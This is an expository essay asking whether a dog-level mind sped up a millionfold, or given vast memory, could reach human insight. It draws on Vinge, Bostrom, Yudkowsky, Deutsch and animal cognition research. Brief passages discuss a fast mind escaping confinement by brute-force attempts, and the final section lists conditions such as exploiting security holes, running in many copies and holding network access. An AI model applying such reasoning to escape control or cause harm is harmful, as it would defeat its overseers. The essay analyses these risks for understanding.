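In an ordinary house, the sped-up dog would spend almost all its time waiting, because it would see only 8.8 hours of events in a thousand years of its own time. To the dog, a ball that was in the air for two seconds would seem to stay there for 23 days. If its owner fed it every twelve hours, its meals would seem nearly 1,400 years apart. A screen showing 60 pictures a second would seem to change once every 4.6 hours.

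*Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind could cope with a slow world by being very tiny or by being virtual. A tiny body can move and turn more quickly, and a virtual world can run at the same speed as the mind. A thousand years of "doggy living" in one night would therefore require a simulation of the garden, the other dogs and the squirrels, all running a million times faster than normal. The dog could learn only what the simulation contained. The simulation's makers could add a school, but the dog would still have to be able to learn from the lessons.

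A human-level mind would have the same shortage but could do more with each observation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discusses the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast senses and hands. He thinks a fast mind is better pictured as a whole human civilisation in a box with slow internet access, working out everything it can from the data it gets, than as a lone spirit trapped in a statue. He accepts that such a mind might still spend much of its own time waiting. In a footnote, he jokes about a machine that takes over the world in four days but has to wait twenty thousand subjective years for a delivery of proteins.

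The civilisation in the box can use its waiting time because its members can reason from a few clues to causes they have never seen. Sped-up dogs in the same box would have the same time and data but would learn far less.

### Animals that see faster than people

Some animals already take in the world faster than we do, which provides a small natural test of whether speed brings understanding. Biologists measure the speed of sight by making a light flash faster and faster until it looks steady. The rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker fusion frequency. They either train the animal to choose between flickering and steady lights, or record the electrical response of its retina. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected results for 34 vertebrate species, including these:

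| Species | Flashes per second at which a light looks steady | Brain mass (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | 3.6 |
| Pigeon | 100 | 2.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 | 92 |
| Dog | 80 | 80 |
| Human | 60 | 1,300 |
| American red squirrel | 60 | 4.0 |
| Cat | 55 | 28 |
| Rat | 39 | 2.3 |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 30 |

By this measure, a dog sees a third faster than a person. A ground squirrel sees twice as fast as a person, though its brain is less than a three-hundredth the size. Pigeons see two and a half times as fast as rats, though their brains have the same mass.

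Healy and colleagues found that species with faster sight tended to have small bodies, high metabolic rates and bright surroundings. Together, these factors accounted for 79 per cent of the variation between species. Including brain mass, which was available for 28 of the species, didn't change these relationships. University of Galway's *Fast-paced lives demand faster vision* describes a later study of 237 species, which found that an animal's way of life strongly predicts how fast it sees. Flying species saw about twice as fast as those that don't fly, and animals that chase agile prey saw faster than those that eat slow or stationary food.

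Fast sight uses a lot of energy, so it benefits an animal only if the animal can act on what it sees. Healy and colleagues suggest that large animals can't turn quickly enough to benefit from the extra detail. *The speed of sight* explains that slow sight can be an advantage in dim light because the eye combines light over a longer period. The sped-up dog in an ordinary body would have an extreme version of the large animal's problem, since it would see events in time but its body would be too slow to do much about them.

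This is only a modest test, because flicker measures the speed of vision rather than thought, and some of the recordings come from the retina alone. The differences are also less than a thousandfold, which is tiny compared with a factor of a million. *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, a systematic review, gives a range from 0.57 flashes a second for a snail to between 300 and 500 for a beetle, though the researchers who measured the beetle admitted that their figure was not accurate. Still, squirrels and pigeons show that an animal can process what it sees faster than we do without understanding more of it.

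### Searching faster

Speed is most useful to a mind that finds things by trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, the mind makes r attempts a year at normal speed, and a speed-up multiplies that rate by k. If the attempts are independent, the average wait in years is:

wait = 1 / (p × r × k)

A mind that makes 10,000 attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, would take 100,000 years on average to succeed. Running it a million times faster would cut the average wait to about five weeks. Vinge's thousand years would probably not be enough, since the mind would make ten million attempts and have only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, the mind will never succeed at any speed.

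Dogs can do some things by trial and error. Suppose a dog opens a certain latch by accident once in 10,000 tries, and makes 100 tries a day. It will get out after 100 days on average. A simulated dog with a simulated latch, both running a million times faster, will get out in under nine seconds on average. So Vinge's worry about confinement also applies to a fast animal-level mind, which could get past any lock that opens after enough blind attempts, provided that the attempts themselves speed up.

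Calculus is different, because it is hard to say what would count as an attempt. A dog walking over a keyboard could in principle type a correct proof, so p isn't zero. But for a proof of 200 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁹⁵, and running the dog a million times faster would only raise it to about 1 in 10²⁸⁹ in the same outside time. The dog also wouldn't know which page to keep, because it can recognise an open gate but not a valid proof. If "human insight" means understanding the proof rather than producing it by luck, we have no reason to think that more attempts of this kind would bring the dog any closer to it.

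Recognising partial success can help a mind much more than speed. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, and each guess at a step has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. A mind that has to guess all ten steps at once has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance per attempt. If it normally makes 10,000 attempts a year, a million-fold speed-up would still leave an average wait of ten billion years, because it only makes up for three of the ten steps. A mind that can tell when it has a step right, and keep it, needs only about 1,000 guesses in total, which would take about five weeks at normal speed.

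Natural selection can produce complex adaptations without any insight because it keeps partial successes. Mutations occur at random, the useful ones tend to spread, and later mutations build on them. This slow process eventually produced eyes, wings and human brains. But some adaptations will never evolve this way. Yudkowsky points out that a mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread through a population and is half as likely to do so at all. He argues that if every step towards some adaptation were a thousand times less useful, the adaptation would never evolve, rather than just taking longer.

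Natural selection eventually led from animals to human insight, but it changed their brains in the process. Yudkowsky notes that our ancestors' brains grew fourfold over about five million years. If someone simulated a whole evolving population a million times faster, five million years of evolution would take five years, and the animals at the end might be much more intelligent than those at the start. Vinge's question is about a single dog's mind, which can learn but can't evolve.

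Vinge writes that animals can solve problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the world and test possibilities in their heads. We can make an attempt in seconds instead of waiting generations for a result, and we understand which attempts are worth making. We have these advantages even though our neurons don't fire thousands of times faster than a dog's. In the formula, they increase r and p, while faster hardware increases only k.

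### One fast mind or many slow ones

Yudkowsky distinguishes between how much happens in total and how many events can happen in a chain, each depending on the one before, which he calls "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity, no matter how many inventors worked at the same time.

Brains do a huge amount in parallel but can carry out few steps in sequence in a given time. Human neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, although billions of neurons may take part. Computers are much better at long sequences. Yudkowsky calculates that if one conversation had continued without a break for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, it would contain about a trillion remarks. A single processor from 2013 could perform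 about a hundred times as many simple operations, one after another, in a day.

If a dog's neurons are about as fast as ours, a million-fold speed-up would let its brain carry out a hundred million steps in sequence every second. A million ordinary dogs would perform the same total number of steps, but each could complete only a hundred in sequence in that second. This makes no difference for independent attempts, so a million dogs, each with its own copy of the latch, would on average get their first success as soon as one dog working a million times faster. But if a job takes ten hours of work, and one of those hours consists of steps that must happen in order, a million workers would still need at least an hour, while one worker at a million-fold speed would finish in less than a twentieth of a second.

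The world's hundreds of millions of dogs together live through a thousand years of experience every few minutes, and none has shown any sign of learning calculus. This is good evidence that a dog is extremely unlikely to learn it by luck, but it doesn't fully answer Vinge's question. Each real dog starts almost from scratch and dies after a dozen years or so, whereas Vinge's hypothetical dog could build on a thousand years of its own learning. The long life would help only if the dog could remember the results of one step and use them in the next, and running its mind faster doesn't increase its memory.

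Large groups also struggle to turn their numbers into better thinking. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. According to Yudkowsky, the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky suggests that the players lost much of their combined ability because they had to communicate in words and couldn't copy one another's analysis or skill directly. The evidence is weak, because most of the voters were not strong players, and Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.

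*Superintelligence 5* goes further and suggests that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group may still have an advantage because its members often have different knowledge and approaches, but the guide replies that a fast mind could also try different approaches, one after another. That works only if the mind is flexible enough to vary its approach, since a dog that repeats the same approach a million times gains nothing from the repetition.

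### One human against many fast chimpanzees

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used chimpanzees to make a similar point in an online debate. He thought it obvious that one human would do far better at science and technology than many chimpanzees working together at very high speed. By the same reasoning, he thought it plausible that a mind like a human brain scaled up threefold could beat many ordinary human-like minds running fast.

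His opponent replied that the most important difference between people and chimpanzees is language, not brain size. A chimpanzee learns only from its own experience, about a hundred million seconds, or roughly three years. A person learns from about a billion seconds, or 32 years, during which language provides a condensed version of what earlier people discovered. What a person can learn therefore grows with the number of people who have lived. The opponent expected bigger brains to bring new skills, but not necessarily another change as important as language. He thought the largest effect of digital minds would probably come from their speed.

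Yudkowsky considers both sides of this dispute. Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but there are many more humans, and they share knowledge far better, so we can't credit the whole achievement to the individual human brain. He then imagines someone replying that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even with a million years and a device that could copy skills directly from one brain to another. A chimpanzee mind running a million times faster would go through those million years in one year.

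The human in Byrnes's comparison has presumably been educated. Someone who had grown up without language or teachers might do very little science, so the comparison is partly between chimpanzees and a whole civilisation. But whether the chimpanzees are limited by their brains or by the lack of a language that lets discoveries accumulate, running them faster wouldn't fix the problem. We can learn much less from the comparison about minds above the human level, because people already have language and can pass on what they learn, and we don't know whether a larger brain would add anything comparable.

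### Could a fast mind build a better one?

The sped-up dog seems to have another way to gain human insight, through what Bostrom calls indirect reach. He thinks a speed superintelligence may lack the direct reach of a mind that is better in kind, but could eventually build such a mind. If a fast human-level mind could do this, we might expect a fast dog to be able to do it too.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, including research. It could study computer science, write programs and test them. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of this work in 8.8 hours, as much as a laboratory of a thousand researchers does in a year, and it could follow one line of thought for much longer than any of them. It still might not design a better mind, because that may require discoveries that minds of human quality can't make at any speed.

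Speeding up the dog's mind would let the dog do more in a day, but it couldn't design a mind at any speed. In Chalmers's argument about machine self-improvement, a system likewise needs some of the ability it is supposed to increase, such as programming skill, before it can begin improving itself.

A system could have this kind of indirect reach without matching people at everything. It might be poor at conversation and very bad at finding its way around a house, yet able to make small improvements to programs and tell which improvements worked. Extra speed could matter a great deal for such a system. Yudkowsky nevertheless doubts that ever-faster hardware will be a key part of an intelligence explosion. When he wrote in 2013, processors had gained little serial speed since 2004, and he expected most progress to come from better algorithms, which change the steps a mind takes as well as how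 quickly it takes them.

People could also use a fast animal-level mind as a tool. They could choose the problem, build the simulation and pick out the useful results, while the mind made millions of attempts. Together they might make discoveries that neither could make alone, but the understanding guiding the search would come from the people.

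## Giving an animal-level mind much more memory

After a thousand years of its own time, the sped-up dog would have forgotten most of what it learned and could still think about only a few things at once. We can ask Vinge's question again about a dog with as much memory as it could use, and the answer depends on which kind of memory we enlarge.

### Working, long-term and external memory

Working memory is the small set of items a mind can hold and manipulate at once. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram puts the limit at perhaps five or seven "chunks" for adults, and lower for young children and other animals. A chunk is whatever the mind treats as a single item, so a familiar name is one chunk, however many letters it has. Long-term memory holds what a mind has learned over its life, such as faces, routes and skills. External memory is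 anything outside the head that stores information, such as a shopping list or a library.

More working memory would change what a dog could notice. To discover the pattern ABAB, for example, it would help to have all four items in mind together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an animal can't even recognise this pattern unless it can remember at least four items. That is a little too strict, because an animal that already knew to compare each item with the last would need to remember only one. The number of possible comparisons also rises faster than the number of items. Two items make one pair, four make six, and seven make 21.

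Language depends on working memory in a similar way. In "The ball the dog the girl owned chased rolled away", the reader has to keep the ball, the dog and the girl in mind until reaching their verbs. Wolfram points out that we can't follow a sentence whose phrases nest too deeply for our working memory.

More long-term memory would let the dog keep everything it learned, removing one obstacle to a thousand years of learning. But remembering a situation helps only when the dog meets it again or meets one it recognises as similar. Suppose the right response depends on 20 features, each either present or absent. That makes about a million possible situations, and a dog that met a new one every second would see them all in 12 days. With 40 features, it would need 35,000 years. Running everything a million times faster would cut this to 13 days, but adding another 20 features would raise it to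 more than 36,000 years. Real dogs manage with far fewer examples because they generalise, and more memory doesn't make them better at generalising.

A memory that someone else has filled can replace a lot of thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a stored list of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Such a machine could talk like a person without any intelligence of its own, though the people who wrote the list would have needed a lot of intelligence.

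External memory lets a mind solve problems too large for its working memory. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper only has to handle a few digits at a time. But a notebook would be useless to a dog, because dogs can't read or write.

### Bostrom's genius dogs

In October 1997 Bostrom, then a graduate student, suggested a way to train dogs to use a notebook. In a message to an online mailing list, Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's brain would. He then gave a joking recipe for dogs that perform like geniuses:

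1. Get twenty poodles.
2. Spend a few months teaching them the basic operations of a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer. The dogs see coloured lights as input and answer by pushing with a paw.
3. Copy the trained dogs' brains into a simulation on a "Jupiter brain", the planet-sized computer of science fiction.
4. Show the simulated dogs a tape of symbols by stimulating their optic nerves, and read their answers from the nerves that control their muscles.
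5. Write the instructions along one side of the tape, so that the dogs don't have to remember them. The dogs run back and forth along the tape and carry out one simple instruction after another.
6. Take the answer that most of the dogs give as the answer of the whole group, and give a simulated electric shock to any dog that disagrees.
7. Use this machine to run a program for general intelligence, or to simulate the brain of a human genius.

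In the recipe, the planet-sized computer gives the dogs speed and the tape gives them unlimited external memory. Their working memory and understanding stay the same.

### Why a simple controller with enough tape can compute anything

Alan Turing described the Turing machine in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with one symbol, and a controller that reads one square at a time. The controller is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

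These rules add 1 to a binary number, starting at its rightmost digit:

| Symbol on the square | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move one square left and repeat |
| 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Blank | 1 | Stop |

If the tape reads 1011, which is eleven in binary, the controller changes the last 1 to 0, the next 1 to 0 and the 0 before that to 1, then stops. The tape now reads 1100, or twelve, so the controller has added one without understanding what a number is.

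The tape matters because a controller without one can't do some very simple jobs. Suppose a controller with ten states has to check whether a row of red lights is followed by an equal number of green ones. At least two of the eleven counts from 0 to 10 red lights must leave it in the same state. If those are 3 and 9, it will react the same way to whatever comes next, so three green lights will produce the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers must be wrong. Running the controller faster wouldn't help. With a tape, the same kind of simple controller can make a mark for every light and then cross off the red and green marks in pairs, however many there are.

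Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others, a property called computational universality. Any table of rules is a finite list, so we can write it on the tape. A universal machine keeps that list on one part of the tape and, on another part, a copy of the tape the original machine would have used, with notes of that machine's state and position. It finds the rule that applies, makes the change, updates its notes and starts again. To make it do a different job, we only have to change the tape's contents. In 1962 Marvin Minsky designed a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, which make only 28 combinations, and a clever dog might well be able to learn 28 responses to coloured lights.

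Bostrom also needs two assumptions about minds. The first is Church's thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. Nobody can strictly prove this, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but no one has found a counterexample. The second is that the brain does nothing beyond computation. Bostrom sets aside the physicist Roger Penrose's arguments against this.

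Universality doesn't limit how long the work takes. Suppose simulating one second of a genius's thought takes 10¹⁵ steps. At one step per second, the dogs would need about 32 million years, and at a million times that speed they would still need 32 years.

A single wrong symbol can also ruin everything that follows. Bostrom includes twenty dogs because they won't all get bored at the same moment. If the dogs vote on each step and each independently makes a mistake one time in ten, half or more of them will be wrong about once in 140,000 steps. Over a billion steps, the vote would still fail thousands of times. With a hundred dogs, half or more would be wrong less than once in 10²³ steps. Unreliable animals can therefore make a very reliable machine, but only if their mistakes are independent, because voting won't help if all the dogs confuse the same pair of colours.

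### Is it the dogs that are intelligent?

Yudkowsky (1997) replied the same day, saying Bostrom was entirely wrong. He wrote that it doesn't matter whether a person, a dog or a computer carries out the steps, because "it's the program that's intelligent or not". He thought Bostrom had made much the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle.

Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. He follows a rule book for manipulating the characters and sends out answers so good that people outside think a Chinese speaker is inside. Since the man understands neither the questions nor the answers, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the notes, and that the whole system understands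 Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that the man's head would then contain two minds, and one of them would understand Chinese while the other wouldn't.

Searle and Bostrom both looked for intelligence or understanding in whoever follows the rules, but drew opposite conclusions. Searle thought that nothing in the room understands Chinese because the man doesn't. Bostrom suggested in his message that because the output shows genius, the dogs perform at the level of a genius. Both arguments fail if a whole system can have different abilities from its parts. Anders Sandberg (1997), a neuroscientist on the same list, pointed out that our neurons aren't intelligent either.

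Bostrom conceded the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and called his original message "rather silly". Yudkowsky compared the dispute to the puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, which depends on what "sound" means. But Hal Finney (1997), a software developer, made an objection that doesn't depend on definitions. The recipe assumes that somebody already has a superintelligent program, who could run it far more efficiently on an ordinary computer. The dogs don't help with writing the program, which is the only difficult part.

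This is a strong objection to using the recipe to answer Vinge's question. Unlimited memory lets the dogs carry out a genius's thoughts, but someone else has to supply those thoughts. Without a program on the tape, the dogs would produce nothing of interest, even with endless blank squares.

Bostrom responded with a hypothesis about a person of normal intelligence who knows the basics of programming and has an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms. He suggested that we could teach this person in less than a week how to program the computer to become superintelligent. He thought that a program for general intelligence might fit on the back of an envelope, and that nobody had found it because it would be hopelessly inefficient on real computers. For example, it might simulate evolution from the early Earth onwards.

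In a later message, Bostrom noted a difficulty with this. A computer with unlimited speed and memory could try every possible program, but someone would still have to devise an automatic test to tell which ones were intelligent, since checking them by hand would take far too long. An ordinary IQ test wouldn't work, because the search would find a program that could answer only those particular questions.

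### Is a difference in quality only a difference in speed and memory?

Anyone who can follow simple rules can work as a universal Turing machine, given enough paper and time. It seems to follow that a person could eventually do anything a superintelligence could. If so, quality superintelligence, which Bostrom later listed separately from speed superintelligence, would be speed superintelligence with more memory.

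The argument uses "can do" in two senses. A person can carry out any computation if given the program, but may not be able to find the program. Two identical computers are equally universal, yet one may play chess well while the other moves at random, because they run different programs. Universality guarantees that the second computer could run the first one's program, but not that it would ever find that program. Sandberg similarly argued that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given time, but doesn't improve its ability to find good solutions.

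Wolfram also thinks that universality is the wrong place to look for differences between brains. In his view, almost any system above a low threshold of complexity can perform computations as sophisticated as any other's. He thinks brains are special because they reduce sensory detail to a few useful concepts, which lets them predict what matters without simulating everything. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions of concepts. This is speculation, but it explains how a larger memory might improve a mind's quality. The added memory would have to hold more concepts and the connections between them, which blank storage alone doesn't provide.

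### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, no alien or machine could be as far beyond us in understanding as we are beyond ants.

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that because our brains can run any program, their only hardware limits are speed and memory, and we can add more of both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argues, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He thinks the ability to create explanations comes from software, a program that people have and other animals lack.

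Deutsch thinks a dog or an ape wouldn't gain much from more memory. He says that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could in principle give it a full human intellect, although making them would be highly immoral. The ape has far less memory than a person, but he guesses it would have enough, because we never use all of ours at once. For example, he isn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano while he talks about physics. He reaches the same conclusion about apes as Yudkowsky and Finney did about the poodles, that the program is what matters.

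Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that some animals seem to form theories. A cat may work out that it can open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it. If that is a limited form of creativity, human creativity might have limits too. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a sophisticated program that produces suitable behaviour in places the cat has never seen, just as a wolf's genes let it chase a rabbit through unfamiliar trees. He doesn't count this as creativity, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. Telling a story about the chase would be creative, but no wolf does that. The reply is coherent, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can attribute almost any clever act by an animal to an inherited program.

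Patel also doubted that all people are universal explainers. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except those with serious brain damage, though they might have to learn a whole culture first and might not want to. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch answered that adults might treat the twins alike because of some trait that nobody has identified, which is possible but can't be checked without knowing the trait.

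In the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter points out, like Goldfeder and colleagues, that no brain has unlimited memory, and adds that we can't wipe our brains and load them with something new. A limit on how much we can hold then also limits which theories we can entertain. Deutsch would say that we can always add more memory, and he quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A commenter replies that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together, as in the Chinese room.

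Another objection is that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. A kindergartner could learn to carry out every operation in a piece of advanced mathematics, one symbol at a time, without knowing why anyone would do this or being able to work out a forgotten step. The commenter accepts that a person whose brain slowly gained new parts might come to understand anything, but doubts that this person could explain it all to an ordinary human.

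Another commenter in the same discussion points out that we also can't confirm that we are universal explainers by looking for an idea we can't have, because we couldn't think of it. Deutsch's hardware argument is much better supported than his software one, because we have a proof that simple machines can be universal computers but no similar proof that anything is a universal explainer.

### Does memory separate people from other apes?

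The best-known experiment on chimpanzee memory seems to show that chimpanzees can do well on memory tests, which we would not expect if memory were the main difference between human and animal minds. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested a young chimpanzee called Ayumu on a touchscreen. Five numerals appeared in random places, white squares covered them after a fraction of a second, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had covered. He got about 80 per cent right even when the numerals were visible for only 0.21 seconds. University students did about as well when they had 0.65 seconds, but got only about 40 per cent right at 0.21 seconds.

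But Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the students hadn't. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people reached Ayumu's accuracy after practice, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that trained students could match or beat him. The original result therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. It still shows that at least one chimpanzee can briefly remember five items and their positions.

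Later work from the same institute has a similar problem. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* compared four chimpanzees with five people who were new to the task of touching four numerals in order. Two of the chimpanzees, Ayumu and Cleo, took about 0.7 seconds to respond with both one-digit and two-digit numerals. People took about 1 second with one-digit numerals and 1.5 seconds with two-digit ones. These times measure how fast a practised animal responds and are little evidence of how much it can hold in mind.

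The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2008 that chimpanzees can work with only two items at a time, give or take one. Part of his evidence is that about a quarter of the chimpanzees in one well-studied group never learn to crack nuts, which requires coordinating a nut, a stone hammer and a stone anvil. Read thinks people's larger working memory allowed them to use recursion, the nesting of one idea inside another that language uses. He returned to the question in *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory* (Manrique, Read and Walker, 2024).

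Ayumu's memory for five numerals may be consistent with a limit of two or three, because remembering a picture of the screen is different from keeping several objects in mind while working out how to use them together. But nut-cracking is an indirect measure of memory. A chimpanzee might fail to learn it because it lost interest or had few chances to watch a skilled adult.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make a broader version of the argument in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. Many psychologists explain human intelligence by a single special ability, such as language or understanding other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a general difference in how much information people can process and share between memory, attention and learning could explain the evidence for each of these equally well. They think genetic changes increased this capacity gradually,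 and that the increase produced new kinds of ability, as in the ABAB example. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says people have underestimated how far small increases can lead to "big leaps in intelligence".

This theory gives the most support to the idea that more memory could make a dog smarter, but it wouldn't predict much improvement from a bigger store alone. Cantlon and Piantadosi's capacity includes how quickly information moves between parts of the mind. Giving a dog a huge long-term memory but the same narrow connections would increase only one part of that capacity. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review that compares monkeys with people, also finds more than one difference. People have much more developed working memory and a greatly enlarged region at the very front of the brain that seems to help with abstract ideas and with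 linking events far apart in time.

### The explanation from culture

A rival account is that people are intelligent mainly because they learn from one another. Some of the evidence comes from a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The chimpanzees and children differed only on the social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone. The children got about 74 per cent of these right and the apes only about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special social skills that let them absorb their culture, and that this learning later produces the wider gap between adult humans and apes.

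The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the argument in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived well for thousands of years. In 1861, members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia ate a local plant called nardoo without preparing it as Aboriginal people did, and it made them weaker. The explorers had human brains and years of education, but they lacked the knowledge generations of local people had built up. Henrich thinks most human achievements depend on this sort of inherited knowledge, which no individual could work out alone.

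This account also gives memory a large role, since culture is a kind of memory held mostly outside any one person's head. Culture explains better than brain size why human abilities kept growing after our brains had stopped changing much. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* examined sequences of signs left by some of the first hunter-gatherers of our species in Central Europe. These sequences could carry roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, but clearly less than later protocuneiform or true writing. The later systems probably owed more to earlier inventions than to better brains.

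The two accounts are partly compatible. A child needs a good memory to learn a language or a long recipe, but even an excellent memory is of little use without something worth learning. Herrmann's results are a problem for a simple theory in which greater capacity improves everything equally, because the children were ahead only on social tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that watching and copying another person takes more memory and attention than finding hidden food. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need social and physical tasks that demand the same amount of memory.

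The accounts make different predictions about a chimpanzee with far more working memory. If capacity is what matters, it might begin to notice patterns and combine tools in ways no chimpanzee has before. If culture is what matters, it would have little to fill its memory with unless people taught it, and it would need the social skills to learn from them.

### Experiments on animals with improved memory

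Nobody has given an animal a human-sized memory, but several experiments have made small improvements. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues altered the NMDA receptors of mice. These are channels in brain cells that help strengthen the connection between two cells when both are active at about the same time. Young animals have more of a component called NR2B, which keeps the channels open longer, and Tang's group gave adult mice extra copies of the gene for it.

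The researchers let the mice explore two objects, later replaced one, and measured how much time the mice spent on the new one. After an hour, the altered mice and ordinary mice did equally well. After one day and three days, the altered mice remembered the old object better, but after a week their advantage was gone. They also learned faster in a water maze and in tests that used mild electric shocks. In 2001, another team that included some of the same researchers found that such mice were more sensitive to lasting pain, so the change affected more than learning.

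Xiaoning Han and colleagues (2013) put human cells into mice instead. They used cells that develop into glia, which support neurons and help regulate the connections between them. According to the review *Human astrocytes*, they grafted these cells into the brains of newborn mice with weakened immune systems, where the cells spread and grew into large, complex astrocytes, a type of glial cell. Calcium signals travel three times faster in human astrocytes than in those of mice, according to Scientific American's *Putting Rocket Raccoon's Hippocampus Into Hyperdrive*. The mice with human cells showed nearly 10 per cent more long-term potentiation, the strengthening of connections that underlies learning, and did better on every behavioural test, including mazes and fear learning. Grafts of mouse glia brought no such improvement, so the human cells seem to have made the difference.

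In a later experiment by the same laboratory, human cells came to make up about half the cells in the mice's brains. These mice also did better on memory tests, but their neurons were still mouse neurons. Smithsonian magazine's *Half the Cells in This Mouse's Brain Are Human* quotes Steven Goldman, who led the work, as saying that it was "still a mouse brain".

A better test score doesn't always mean a more human mind. *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* found that grafted human glia with a mutation linked to Alzheimer's disease improved spatial learning in mice, but cautioned that results from such grafts should be interpreted carefully.

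Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, gave rhesus monkeys copies of a human gene involved in brain growth. The monkeys' brains didn't become larger, but they matured more slowly, as human brains do. Their cortical grey matter reached its peak volume an average of 164 days later than in ordinary monkeys. In the memory test, a monkey saw a coloured shape and had to pick it out again after a delay of up to 32 seconds. The altered monkeys were more accurate at every delay and responded faster. The P-value for all delays combined was 0.00075, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the two groups were really the same, but the P-value doesn't measure the size of the difference.

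Only five altered monkeys survived for the later tests, so one or two unusual animals could have had a large effect on the results. Martin Styner, a co-author who had trained students to analyse the brain scans, told MIT Technology Review that he had considered taking his name off the paper. Bing Su, who led the research, agreed that the small number of animals was a limitation.

Su's group then tried another human gene. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared how well four monkeys with the gene and four ordinary ones could get food out of holes of different sizes in a board. At three to four years old, the altered monkeys took longer than the ordinary ones, but at seven to eight they were quicker and more successful. Testing them only at the younger age would have suggested that the gene made them worse at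 the task. The task requires skilled hands as well as planning, so it isn't a clean measure of intelligence.

The memory tests in these experiments mostly measure how long an animal remembers something or how quickly it learns, not how many things it can hold in mind at once. A monkey in Shi's test has to remember one coloured shape. Read's theory, and much of Cantlon and Piantadosi's, concerns how many items a mind can combine, so a fairer test would increase that number and look for new kinds of behaviour, such as recognising longer patterns or using one tool to make another. The improvements so far have also been small, so the lack of dramatic change is only weak evidence against these theories. Su doesn't expect his monkeys to become anything more than monkeys, which he told MIT Technology Review would be "impossible by introducing only a few human genes".

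## How a fast, well-resourced system can do harm without human-level understanding

Extra speed or memory makes a limited mind dangerous only in some settings. Five conditions matter most:

- The system has an ability that counts in the setting, such as finding security holes or placing trades.
- It acts quickly compared with whoever defends against it.
- It runs in many copies.
- It has access to money, machines or networks.
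- Its target can't adapt in time, either because nobody has a remedy or because nobody has applied it.

A system doesn't need general intelligence to do harm. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician John Sotos points out that small-brained snakes bite five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand of them. A brilliant mind that could neither communicate nor move anything would harm nobody. Sotos compares such a mind to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed.

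A system that works by trial and error, like the sped-up dog at its latch, can make up for a low chance of success with speed. Adding copies and a time limit gives a formula that covers most of the conditions:

expected successes = p × r × n × T

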